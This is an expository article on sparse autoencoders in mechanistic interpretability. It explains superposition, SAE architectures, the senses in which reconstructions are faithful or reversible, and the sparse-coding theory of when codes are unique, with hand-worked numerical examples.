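# Translating neural network activations into features and back: when it is faithful and reversible

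## How are activations turned into features and back?

Each layer of a neural network computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each input position and passes it to the next layer. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a network computes, and how, from its activations and weights. In a large language model, an activation has thousands of entries, and a single entry seldom means much by itself. Researchers therefore rewrite the activation as a short list of features, each with a direction in activation space and a strength on the given input. They then rebuild the activation from the list to see how much the list has captured. The usual tool for both steps is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a larger one.

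### Activations, the residual stream and neurons

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a starting vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every layer reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result back in. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones.

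The MLP multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce an output the same size as the stream. The numbers in the middle are the neurons, typically four for every dimension of the residual stream. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, neurons are natural units to inspect. The residual stream has no such units, because rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would change every coordinate without changing the model's behavior.

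### Why researchers look for features

Some neurons respond to one recognizable thing, such as a curve in an image, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also cites an earlier example, a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and still dispute how common they are in large models.

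The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives two reasons to find this plausible. First, a space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. Second, most features are absent from most inputs, so features with overlapping directions seldom interfere. The paper also demonstrates superposition in a tiny network that had to store five features in two numbers. When the features occurred often, the network stored only the two most important, on perpendicular axes. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time,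 it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

This shows that superposition can happen, but not that it explains the neurons of a large model. Polysemantic neurons have other possible causes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which two features lie on perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the directions do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues describe another cause, using the example of a single on-off neuron that helps predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next. The average loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one token and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favors the neuron that fires for two.

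Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature" without committing to any, and Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Below, a feature is one element of a dictionary that some method has learned. A true feature is a unit the network itself is presumed to use. Researchers know the true features for certain only in synthetic data, because they built those features into the data.

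### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a code z, the full list of feature coefficients, and the decoder turns the code into a reconstruction x̂:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

If x has n entries, z has M, with M much larger than n. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, which together make up the dictionary. Decoding is therefore plain addition: start from the bias b_dec and add each direction multiplied by its coefficient. The encoder takes one weighted sum per feature, adds a bias, and applies a function f that sets most of the results to zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases over a large sample of activations (8 billion in the case of Bricken and colleagues) to make this loss small:

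loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, the vector left when x̂ is subtracted from x. The second is a sparsity penalty, where S grows with the number or the size of the nonzero coefficients and λ sets its weight. Neither term refers to what a feature means to a human reader, or to what the later layers do with the activation. (Training a sparse model of this kind to predict a layer's output from its input gives a transcoder instead.)

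Encoding is much harder than decoding because it must recover M numbers from only n. Bricken and colleagues compare it to inverting "a very rectangular matrix", which is possible only because most of the M numbers are zero. Finding the sparsest exact answer is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Bricken and colleagues instead used a single pass through an encoder, partly because it takes little enough compute to run on billions of activations. They also worried that a slower, stronger search might find features that the network itself cannot extract, since its MLP layers are built much like the encoder.

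SAEs differ mainly in how f and S determine which features fire. Suppose the encoder's sums for four features are 3.0, 0.9, 0.2 and −1.0, and the 0.2 is only interference from other features.

The early SAEs used ReLU with an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the coefficients. ReLU alone does not remove the spurious 0.2. The penalty pushes it toward zero, but because the penalty depends on the size of the coefficients as well as their number, it shrinks the genuine ones too. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes the dilemma. Lowering every bias by 0.5 removes the 0.2 but also reduces 3.0 and 0.9 to 2.5 and 0.4. Training usually holds the directions at length one, because otherwise halving the coefficients and doubling the lengths of the directions would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

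TopK keeps the k largest sums and needs no penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models at OpenAI in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. With k = 2, the code keeps 3.0 and 0.9 at full size. TopK gives every activation k features, however simple or complicated the activation is. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed this requirement by keeping the largest k × B coefficients across a batch of B activations, and found that activations then used from one to more than 80 features. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch, so the code for one activation does not depend on which others are processed with it.

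In JumpReLU, Rajamanoharan and colleagues give each feature its own learned threshold. Sums below the threshold become zero and sums above it pass unchanged, so a threshold of 0.5 would again leave 3.0 and 0.9. They penalize the number of nonzero coefficients directly. Because this number changes in jumps, it gives ordinary training no slope to follow, so they estimate the slope of the average loss from the sums close to the threshold.

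### What a feature looks like, and how to score a dictionary

The directions an SAE learns are unlabeled. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers usually collect the texts on which its coefficient is largest, then read them or have a language model summarize them. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists this way of collecting texts as MaxAct. One feature that Bricken and colleagues examined closely responds to Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. The neuron that tracked the feature best responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was only a small part.

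Two numbers appear in almost every paper on SAEs. L0 is the average number of features with nonzero coefficients per activation. Variance explained compares the reconstruction error with the error of a crude guess that always answers with the mean activation x̄:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than the mean scores 0. For a given training method and dictionary size, lowering L0 generally makes the reconstruction less accurate. In the extreme case, a dictionary could score well on both measures and still reveal no structure. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation with a single feature by having a separate direction for each one.

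Variance explained can also overstate how well a dictionary of ordinary size reconstructs activations. It weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, and in many models one direction dominates because a few coordinates take enormous values at certain tokens. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. If that direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total. For Qwen-2.5-7B the factor was roughly 890, and SAEs that explained 99.96% of the total variance missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

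### An example by hand

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates superposition with three colors stored in two dimensions, and a case of that size is small enough to work through on paper. Take three directions of length one in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.866), d3 = (−0.5, −0.866)

Let the first feature have coefficient 2, the second 1 and the third 0. The code (2, 1, 0) decodes to

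x = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.5, 0.866) = (1.5, 0.866).

The simplest one-pass encoder turns x back into features by taking its dot product with each direction and replacing negatives with zero. (Gao and colleagues start training close to this encoder, with encoder weights copied from the decoder.) The dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the encoder returns (1.5, 0, 0), which decodes to (1.5, 0). The error is (0, 0.866). Its squared length is 0.75, against 3 for x, so the round trip loses 25% of the squared length, and the second feature is now zero in the code.

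These errors occur because the directions overlap. Any two of them have a dot product of −0.5, so each feature subtracts half its own coefficient from the readings of the other two. The first feature's reading is therefore 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the second's is 1 − 1 = 0. Shi and colleagues, who use the same three directions, note that the encoder makes no mistake when only one feature is present. A single coefficient t gives readings of t, −t/2 and −t/2, and ReLU removes the two negative ones. The errors come from features that fire together, which is why superposition depends on sparsity.

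The second feature can still be recovered from the activation if the third is known to be absent, because solving two equations for two unknowns gives back 2 and 1. Without that knowledge there are other answers, since the code (3, 2, 1) produces the same activation. A trained encoder could learn weights that get this pair right. For the first feature, weights of (1, 0.577) instead of (1, 0) give exactly 2. But on the code (2, 0, 1) the same weights give 1, which is further from the correct value of 2 than the 1.5 from the plain dot product. One pass applies the same weights whichever features are present, and with these three directions no single choice of weights is right for every pair.

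### From one layer to whole model families

The first SAEs on language models date from 2023. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, worked on a transformer with a single block and 512 neurons, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 features most closely. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues independently reached similar results, published in 2024 as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Also in 2024, Gao and colleagues trained a much larger SAE, with 16 million features, on GPT-4, and an Anthropic team led by Templeton trained one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of those 34 million features fired in a long stretch of text. They reduced the share of such dead features in their own SAE to 7% by changing the starting weights and the loss.

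Since then, much of the effort has gone into public suites of SAEs that cover many layers of a model, so that others don't have to train their own. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the earlier suites, from Gemma Scope, which covered every layer of Google's Gemma 2 models in 2024, through Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B, to Gemma Scope 2 in 2025. They add a suite for the chat-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides 544 SAEs, two for every layer of seven Qwen models, each with roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features and an L0 of 50 or 100. These dictionaries are far smaller than the one for GPT-4, but they are valuable because they cover whole models. Before training, the Qwen Team also discarded activations of extreme length, most of which came from the smaller Qwen3 models and often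 occurred at the first token of a text.

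## What do faithful and reversible mean here?

A translation is reversible if translating back returns the starting point, and faithful if it preserves what matters about the original. Neither definition is precise enough to test. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the starting point can be an activation or a code. Researchers also check whether an SAE's output is faithful in at least five ways, and an SAE can pass one check and fail another.

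### Two round trips

The training loss of an SAE measures the reconstruction error, which is the difference between an activation and the result of encoding and then decoding it. Decoding a code and then encoding the result may not recover the original code, however good the encoder is, because a dictionary with more features than dimensions maps many codes to the same activation.

The three directions in the example worked by hand show why. They add up to zero, so the code (1, 1, 1) decodes to the zero vector. Adding any multiple of (1, 1, 1) to a code therefore leaves the activation unchanged. Every code of the form (2 + t, 1 + t, t), including (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1), decodes to the same activation, (1.5, 0.866). An encoder returns only one code per activation, so it cannot recover them all.

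*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the decoder to a projection that flattens a solid object into a shadow. With M features in n dimensions, there are at least M − n independent ways to change a code without changing the activation. Bricken and colleagues fitted 4,096 features to 512 neurons, so there are at least 3,584 such ways in their case.

Sparsity narrows the choice of codes. If coefficients cannot be negative and at most two features fire, (2, 1, 0) is the only code for (1.5, 0.866). In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) say an encoder has the "round-trip property" if it recovers every sufficiently sparse code from that code's decoded activation. Such an encoder can exist only if no two of those codes decode to the same activation. Song and colleagues argue that training a TopK SAE encourages the property, although the loss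 compares activations, not codes.

Success on one trip does not guarantee success on the other. A dictionary containing only d1 decodes the code 1.5 to the activation (1.5, 0) and recovers the code exactly, but it loses part of the activation (1.5, 0.866). Conversely, an SAE with no reconstruction error recovers every code that its own encoder produced, because decoding the code gives back the original activation. It may not recover a code that a researcher has edited. If the researcher turns one feature up and encodes the resulting activation, several other coefficients may change.

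Part of the difficulty comes from the network rather than the SAE. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many neurons a layer would need to keep its features from interfering. The estimate is the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each feature's share of the total coefficient size. Three features with equal shares count as 3, so storing them in two dimensions means 1.5 features per dimension. Above one feature per dimension, some interference is unavoidable. However, interference does not always lose information, because a limit on how many features fire can still leave only one possible code.

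### Two cheap ways to make a translation exact

A wide autoencoder can copy its input if nothing forces its code to be sparse. For activations with n entries, 2n features are enough, two per axis, pointing in opposite directions. In two dimensions, the directions are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A ReLU encoder turns (1.5, 0.866) into the code (1.5, 0, 0.866, 0), which decodes to exactly (1.5, 0.866). But these features are the original coordinates with positive and negative values separated, so a reader learns nothing from the code that wasn't already visible in the activation. One feature fires for each nonzero coordinate, which means thousands per activation in a large model, compared with 50 or 100 for the SAEs in Qwen-Scope.

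The alternative is to keep the code sparse and store the error, e = x − x̂, alongside it. Adding e to x̂ restores the activation exactly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies this to Google's Gemma-2-2B, with an SAE after each of its 26 layers. On the test prompts, the SAEs left between 6% and 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. With the errors added back, the model gave the same outputs as before. This follows from the definition of e, so it would work with any dictionary, even one whose features never fire, in which case e is the whole activation. It also requires the original activation, because the code alone isn't enough to compute e.

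Carrying the error is still useful for experiments, because it lets researchers change one feature without introducing the SAE's reconstruction errors. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which studies models that control robots, multiplies selected coefficients by a factor α and adds only the resulting change in the reconstruction to the original activation. Each selected feature i then shifts the activation by (α − 1) z_i d_i, and whatever the SAE failed to capture is unchanged.

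The error held fixed during an edit can contain part of the feature under study. The dot-product encoder's error on 2d1 + d2 was (0, 0.866), which equals 0.5d1 + d2. Setting the first coefficient to zero while holding this error fixed leaves a quarter of the first feature in the activation. The second feature is entirely in the error and its coefficient is zero, so scaling that coefficient has no effect.

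In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) make a similar correction to a "replacement model", in which transcoders replace a language model's MLP layers. Without the correction, their largest replacement for an 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. When they add the errors measured on one prompt and freeze the attention patterns and normalization, the outputs on that prompt match the original's exactly. They warn that the two models may still reach those outputs by different mechanisms.

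### Five senses of faithful

| Sense | What has to match | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | The activation and its reconstruction | Squared error or variance explained |
| Readout fidelity | What a linear readout can predict when fitted separately to each | Difference between the two sets of predictions |
| Behavioral fidelity | The model's output before and after splicing | Change in loss, or divergence between the output distributions |
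| Mechanistic faithfulness | How the original and the replacement compute the output | Response to perturbations, or comparison of Jacobians |
| Feature recovery | The learned features and the true ones | Similarity to a known dictionary in synthetic data |

Closeness is the easiest to measure. But as He and colleagues point out, variance explained doesn't measure how the errors affect the rest of the model. A small error in a direction that later layers are sensitive to can matter more than a large error in a direction that has no effect on them.

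Readout fidelity measures which information the reconstructions preserve. A linear readout, or probe, is a weighted sum of an activation's entries, fitted to predict a property of the input, such as its language. Researchers fit a new readout to the reconstructions, so information can move to other coordinates without lowering readout fidelity.

Behavioral fidelity is stricter about position, since the later layers keep their old weights. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, define it as preserved prediction and exclude the question of whether single features are interpretable. They bound the original model's expected loss using the spliced one:

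loss of original ≤ loss of spliced model + average loss gap + Δη

The spliced model here may use only features that appeared in a calibration sample. η is the probability that a new text needs a feature from outside the sample, and Δ is the width of the range in which the loss can fall. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average the absolute size of the gap, so decreases in loss on some texts cannot cancel increases on others. Further terms allow for the limited number of test texts. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call the bound informative if it is lower than the loss of a uniform guess over the vocabulary. This is a weak standard, because a spliced model could meet it and still predict much worse than the original.

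Mechanistic faithfulness became a concern when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that an SAE only represents an activation, so any dictionary that makes the activation understandable is a valid way to view its contents. A transcoder replaces a computation, and it can produce the right outputs using a different method from the original model, just as different sorting algorithms return the same list. Olah demonstrates this with a toy network that computes absolute values. The two methods may give different results on inputs unlike the training data.

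To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues push activations along a feature's direction and check whether the original model responds as the replacement predicts. Another test compares Jacobians, the matrices that record how much each output changes for a small change in each input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) scores real transcoders by the cosine similarity between their Jacobians and those of the layers they replace. Olah does not expect a perfect match even from a good transcoder, because superposition should add small effects that are not worth modeling to the original layer's Jacobian.

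Song and colleagues measure feature recovery by the average absolute cosine between learned directions and true ones, paired to make that average as large as possible. A score of 1 means the directions agree up to order, sign and scale. On synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time, TopK SAEs scored 0.97 and standard ones 0.63. The TopK SAEs had the advantage of the correct dictionary size and k. Nobody can compute this score for a language model because its true features are unknown.

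### Which can hold without which

If an SAE reconstructed every activation exactly, every readout and every output would stay the same. The features could still be wrong. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a short proof for a linear autoencoder whose directions are perpendicular and have length one. Let these directions be the columns of W. The code is z = Wᵀx and the reconstruction is WWᵀx. Now replace W with WQ, where Q is any rotation. Since QQᵀ is the identity,

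(WQ)(WQ)ᵀx = WQQᵀWᵀx = WWᵀx

so the reconstruction of every input is unchanged, but the code is now Qᵀz. A probe that reads the whole code can undo the rotation, whereas one that reads a single coefficient cannot. After a turn of 45 degrees, a signal that was entirely in one coefficient is spread equally over two. The proof does not show that training rotates features in this way, and a sparsity penalty would favor the version that uses one coefficient. It does show that reconstruction error alone cannot separate the two.

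The right features do not guarantee a close reconstruction either. In the three-direction example, the dictionary contained exactly the true directions, but the one-pass encoder computed the wrong coefficients.

Reconstructions can have high readout fidelity and still change the model's behavior. If every reconstruction is its activation with the same rotation applied, a refitted readout can undo the rotation, but the model's unchanged later layers cannot. A large reconstruction error can also leave behavior intact if the error lies in directions that no later layer uses. Identical outputs on a prompt do not establish an identical mechanism, as the error-corrected replacement model of Ameisen and colleagues shows.

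### Equal error, different readouts

Trained SAEs always make some reconstruction error, and two SAEs with the same total error can distribute it differently. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that this distribution affects which readouts the reconstruction preserves, and trains SAEs to control the distribution.

Put n activations in the rows of a matrix X, and let y list a target value for each one. Ridge regression fits a readout to y while penalizing large weights, with the strength of the penalty set by λ. Its predictions are K_X y, where

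K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

Fitting a second readout to the reconstructions X̂ gives K_X̂. The distortion for one target is the squared length of K_X y − K_X̂ y. Deshpande's ridge-prediction distance weights all targets equally:

D² = ‖K_X − K_X̂‖²

The proof needs only two activations, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE could reconstruct them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Each SAE uses one feature per activation, and both have a squared error of 0.25 and the same D². Suppose the target is 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second, with λ = 0.5. A readout fitted to the original activations predicts 0.5 for the first, because the penalty pulls the prediction below 1. A readout fitted to the first SAE's reconstructions predicts 0.69, a squared distortion of 0.037. A readout fitted to the second SAE's reconstructions predicts 0.5, so there is no distortion. If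 the target is instead 0 for the first activation and 1 for the second, the first SAE causes no distortion and the second causes a squared distortion of 0.037.

The difference in this example comes from the penalty, since a readout without one could undo the stretching by rescaling its weights. But the conclusion would hold even without a penalty if each SAE reduced one activation to zero. Their errors would still be equal, and no refitting could recover the target that depended on the missing activation.

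Deshpande also shows that a small reconstruction error limits D when the activations are bounded in size and λ is fixed. A small D does not guarantee a small reconstruction error, because D is zero whenever X̂ is a rotated or mirrored copy of X. The training loss therefore keeps the ordinary error term, which holds the reconstruction in the coordinates that the rest of the model uses, and adds a readout term.

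The effect of the new term is easier to see in a simplified problem where the SAE may keep only a limited number of directions. Omitting a direction with squared strength σ² adds σ² to the squared error but (σ²/(σ² + nλ))² to the readout distance. If one direction has σ² = 100nλ and another has σ² = nλ, omitting the stronger one adds 100 times as much to the squared error but only about four times as much to the readout distance. The directions have the same ranking under both measures, so the new term does not change which ones to keep in this simplified setting. Any change in a real SAE must come from something the simplification leaves out, such as the way a sparse code selects its features. Weighting some targets more heavily can change the ranking. In a synthetic test, this weighting reduced the distortion of the chosen targets by about a quarter, with no measurable increase in reconstruction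 error.

For the main experiment, Deshpande trained three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs on block 8 of GPT-2 small. Each SAE had 16,384 features and an L0 of about 31. The two SAEs in a pair started from the same weights and were trained on the same 100 million tokens in the same order, but only one had the readout term in its loss. On held-out activations, that SAE had 10.6% to 11.4% less readout distortion than the other, while their reconstruction errors differed by about 0.3% at most. With the readout term, about two thirds of the random targets Deshpande tried were clearly better and roughly one in ten were clearly worse.

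Deshpande then spliced the reconstructions into GPT-2. On ordinary web text, the SAEs with the readout term changed the model's output distribution 1% to 2.6% less than their ordinary partners did. They did worse on the indirect-object task, which asks the model to finish a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to" with the right name. The unmodified model got 99.7% of the prompts right, and accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new SAEs than with their partners. An SAE can therefore do better on refitted readouts, and even on average behavior, but worse on a particular task.

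Deshpande also checked whether concepts had become concentrated in fewer features, using another pair of SAEs on the small language model Pythia-160M. On average over 60 families of concepts, probes limited to five features did very slightly worse with the readout term than without it. A single pair is weak evidence of a real disadvantage, but the result does not suggest that preserving readouts also yields cleaner features.

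## When does an activation determine its features?

An activation determines its features only if no other equally sparse code decodes to the same vector. For a known dictionary, this depends on how many features fire and how much their directions overlap. An SAE must also learn the dictionary, so the answer also depends on which features occur together in the data. Mathematicians have proved that recovery is possible in both cases under certain conditions, but nobody has shown that a language model's activations meet them.

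### Unique codes from a known dictionary

If every set of 2k feature directions is linearly independent, an activation has at most one code with k or fewer nonzero coefficients. Suppose two different codes of this kind decoded to the same activation. Their difference would decode to zero and have at most 2k nonzero coefficients, so some set of at most 2k directions would be linearly dependent, contradicting the assumption.

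Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, review the theory that grew from this argument. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. A code with k nonzero coefficients is the only one that sparse if

k < spark / 2

In n dimensions, any n + 1 directions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most n + 1. Random directions reach this maximum with probability 1, so every code with up to n/2 features is unique. For other dictionaries, computing the spark is at least as hard as finding the sparsest code.

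The mutual coherence, μ, is much easier to compute. It is the largest overlap between two different directions, measured as the absolute value of their cosine. It also limits how small the spark can be. Suppose p directions of length one combine to give zero, and let c be the largest coefficient in absolute value. The other p − 1 directions have to cancel that term, but each contributes at most μ|c| along its direction. Hence (p − 1)μ is at least 1, the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, and a code is unique if

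k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

The same bound appears in *Multiple Suboptimal Solutions for Prediction Rules in Gene Expression Data*, where the columns are genes and a sparse solution is a short list of genes that predicts the spread of breast cancer.

For the three directions 120 degrees apart, any two are independent and all three add up to zero, so the spark is 3. The largest overlap μ is 0.5, so 1 + 1/μ is also 3. Both conditions therefore require k < 1.5, which guarantees uniqueness only when a single feature fires. If coefficients can be negative, uniqueness fails with two features, because (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −2) all decode to (1.5, 0.866).

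Of these three codes, only (2, 1, 0) has no negative coefficient. In this example, switching between codes for the same activation raises or lowers all three coefficients together. If a nonnegative code contains a zero, lowering the coefficients makes at least one negative, and raising them makes all three features active. Each activation in the example therefore has at most one nonnegative code with two or fewer active features, whereas the classical conditions guarantee uniqueness only for codes with one active feature. This matters because ReLU, and TopK as SAEs usually apply it, produce no negative coefficients.

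Requiring nonnegative coefficients does not make the code unique for every dictionary. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two SAEs can share a dictionary and a reconstruction error and still assign different codes. Their construction puts four directions in one plane, such as (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894). The activation (1, 1) equals both the sum of the first two directions and 0.745 times the sum of the other two. Both codes have two positive coefficients, so neither sparsity nor sign distinguishes them.

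Low overlap also makes the right code easier to find. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, but Bruckstein and colleagues explain that when a dictionary has little overlap, a sufficiently sparse code is also the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Standard solvers can minimize that sum. In the three-direction example, the nonnegative codes for (1.5, 0.866) have the form (2 + t, 1 + t, t) with t ≥ 0. Their coefficients add up to 3 + 3t, which is smallest when t = 0, so the solver returns (2, 1, 0). If negative coefficients are allowed, it returns (1, 0, −1) instead, whose absolute values add up to 2.

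### The guarantees at realistic sizes

The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues train have 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, and 40 features fire on each activation. With that many directions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.033 (the Welch bound), so the coherence condition can guarantee uniqueness for at most 15 features. For random directions, the largest overlap is usually near 0.2, which lowers the guarantee to two or three features, even though codes with up to 384 features are unique by the spark condition. The coherence guarantee is so much lower because it assumes that every pair of directions overlaps as much as the worst pair.

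Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse vectors from a small number of measurements, gives more generous guarantees. They rest on the restricted isometry property, which requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z, where D is the matrix of feature directions and δ is a small number. Decoding then roughly preserves length. If this holds for every vector with up to 2k nonzero entries, it holds for the difference between any two k-sparse codes, so different codes decode to clearly different activations.

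Random dictionaries usually have the property when n is larger than a constant times k log(M/k), as O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) note in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. With k = 40 features out of M = 4,096, k log(M/k) is about 185, so n = 768 dimensions would be enough if the constant were at most four. But a trained dictionary is not random, and testing it for the property directly would mean checking more than 10⁹⁶ sets of 40 directions.

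The width required also depends on how the features are read back. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in k to read back every combination of k features, whereas sparse optimization can do so with a width proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor. The difference appears even in one dimension, which two rare features can share by pointing in opposite directions. A ReLU then reads both back almost perfectly, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

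All of this assumes that an activation is exactly a sparse sum of directions, but real activations have a remainder, which acts as noise. *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) notes that noise makes sparse recovery unstable in general, and proves that recovery is stable when the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favorable structure. For example, suppose two feature directions are one degree apart. They are linearly independent, so the spark condition doesn't rule them out, but moving an activation by 1.7% of its length can transfer the whole coefficient from one feature to the other.

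### What a one-pass encoder misses

An SAE's encoder may fail to find an activation's code even when that code is unique. An iterative solver runs a new search for each activation, while an SAE applies one learned function to all of them, which researchers call amortized inference. The resulting loss of accuracy is the amortization gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines SAEs as amortized sparse coding and notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for each activation.

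O'Neill and colleagues prove that the usual encoder always has a gap when there are more features than dimensions and two or more can fire together. The worked example was a case of this, since no single choice of weights was right for every pair of its three directions. The general proof has three steps:

1. Suppose the encoder is always right. When feature j fires alone with coefficient 1, let a_ij be the encoder's sum for feature i. Then a_jj must be 1.
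2. When features i and j fire together with coefficients z_i and z_j, the sum for feature i is z_i + a_ij z_j. It has to equal z_i, so a_ij must be zero.
3. Applied to every pair, this makes the table of a_ij an M × M identity matrix, which has rank M. But the encoder computes all its sums from an activation with n entries, so the rank cannot exceed n, which is smaller than M.

The argument uses only the sums of features that fire. TopK and JumpReLU leave those sums unchanged, so they do not avoid the gap. However, O'Neill and colleagues left experiments with them to later work.

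The theorem rules out only an encoder that recovers every possible code exactly. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier proofs that a one-pass encoder can identify the active features with high probability if the codes are random and the weights start close to the true dictionary. Encoders with several layers or repeated steps avoid the rank limit, and in O'Neill and colleagues' synthetic tests they often recovered the codes more accurately.

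Nobody can measure the gap to the true code on real activations, so O'Neill and colleagues compared three dictionaries of 16,896 features, trained on layer 9 of GPT-2 small. An encoder with one hidden layer had a slightly smaller normalized error than the ordinary SAE (0.055 against 0.061) and used fewer features per activation (31 against 36). Its features were also easier to describe. GPT-4o described each sampled feature, then used the description to predict where the feature fires. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83 for this encoder and roughly 0.6 for the ordinary SAE. An iterative solver used only about 19 features per activation, but it had a larger error (0.070) and its features were no easier to describe than the SAE's. O'Neill and colleagues think poor tuning explains the solver's low score.

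The result weakens the argument that encoders should be simple because stronger ones would find features people cannot interpret. Bricken and colleagues worry that a stronger encoder might find features the network itself cannot extract. The result does not address this concern, because a description can predict a feature's activity whether or not the network uses the feature.

### When the dictionary is unknown too

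An SAE is given only activations and has to find both the directions and the codes. It can never recover the order of the features, because renumbering them leaves the reconstructions unchanged. SAE training usually fixes each direction at length one, which settles the scale, but the sign of each direction is still undetermined if coefficients can be negative. A dictionary is identifiable if the activations determine everything else about it. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, ask how much data it takes to identify a dictionary and how many more features than dimensions the dictionary can have.

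When a particular set of k features is active, the activation lies in the k-dimensional subspace spanned by their directions. Enough activations from that subspace determine the subspace but not the feature directions, since many sets of k directions span the same subspace. We can find individual directions from where these subspaces intersect. If two inputs share exactly one active feature, and the other directions are independent enough, their subspaces intersect in a line along that feature's direction.

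Identifiability theorems need assumptions about the data as well as the dictionary. Only a few features can be active at once, and their directions must differ enough that each combination of active features produces activations in a distinct region, or patch, of activation space. The data must contain enough activations on each patch, with coefficients that vary independently. Noise must be small, or the positions of the patches become uncertain. The theorems also assume that each feature is a single direction, which excludes multidimensional features.

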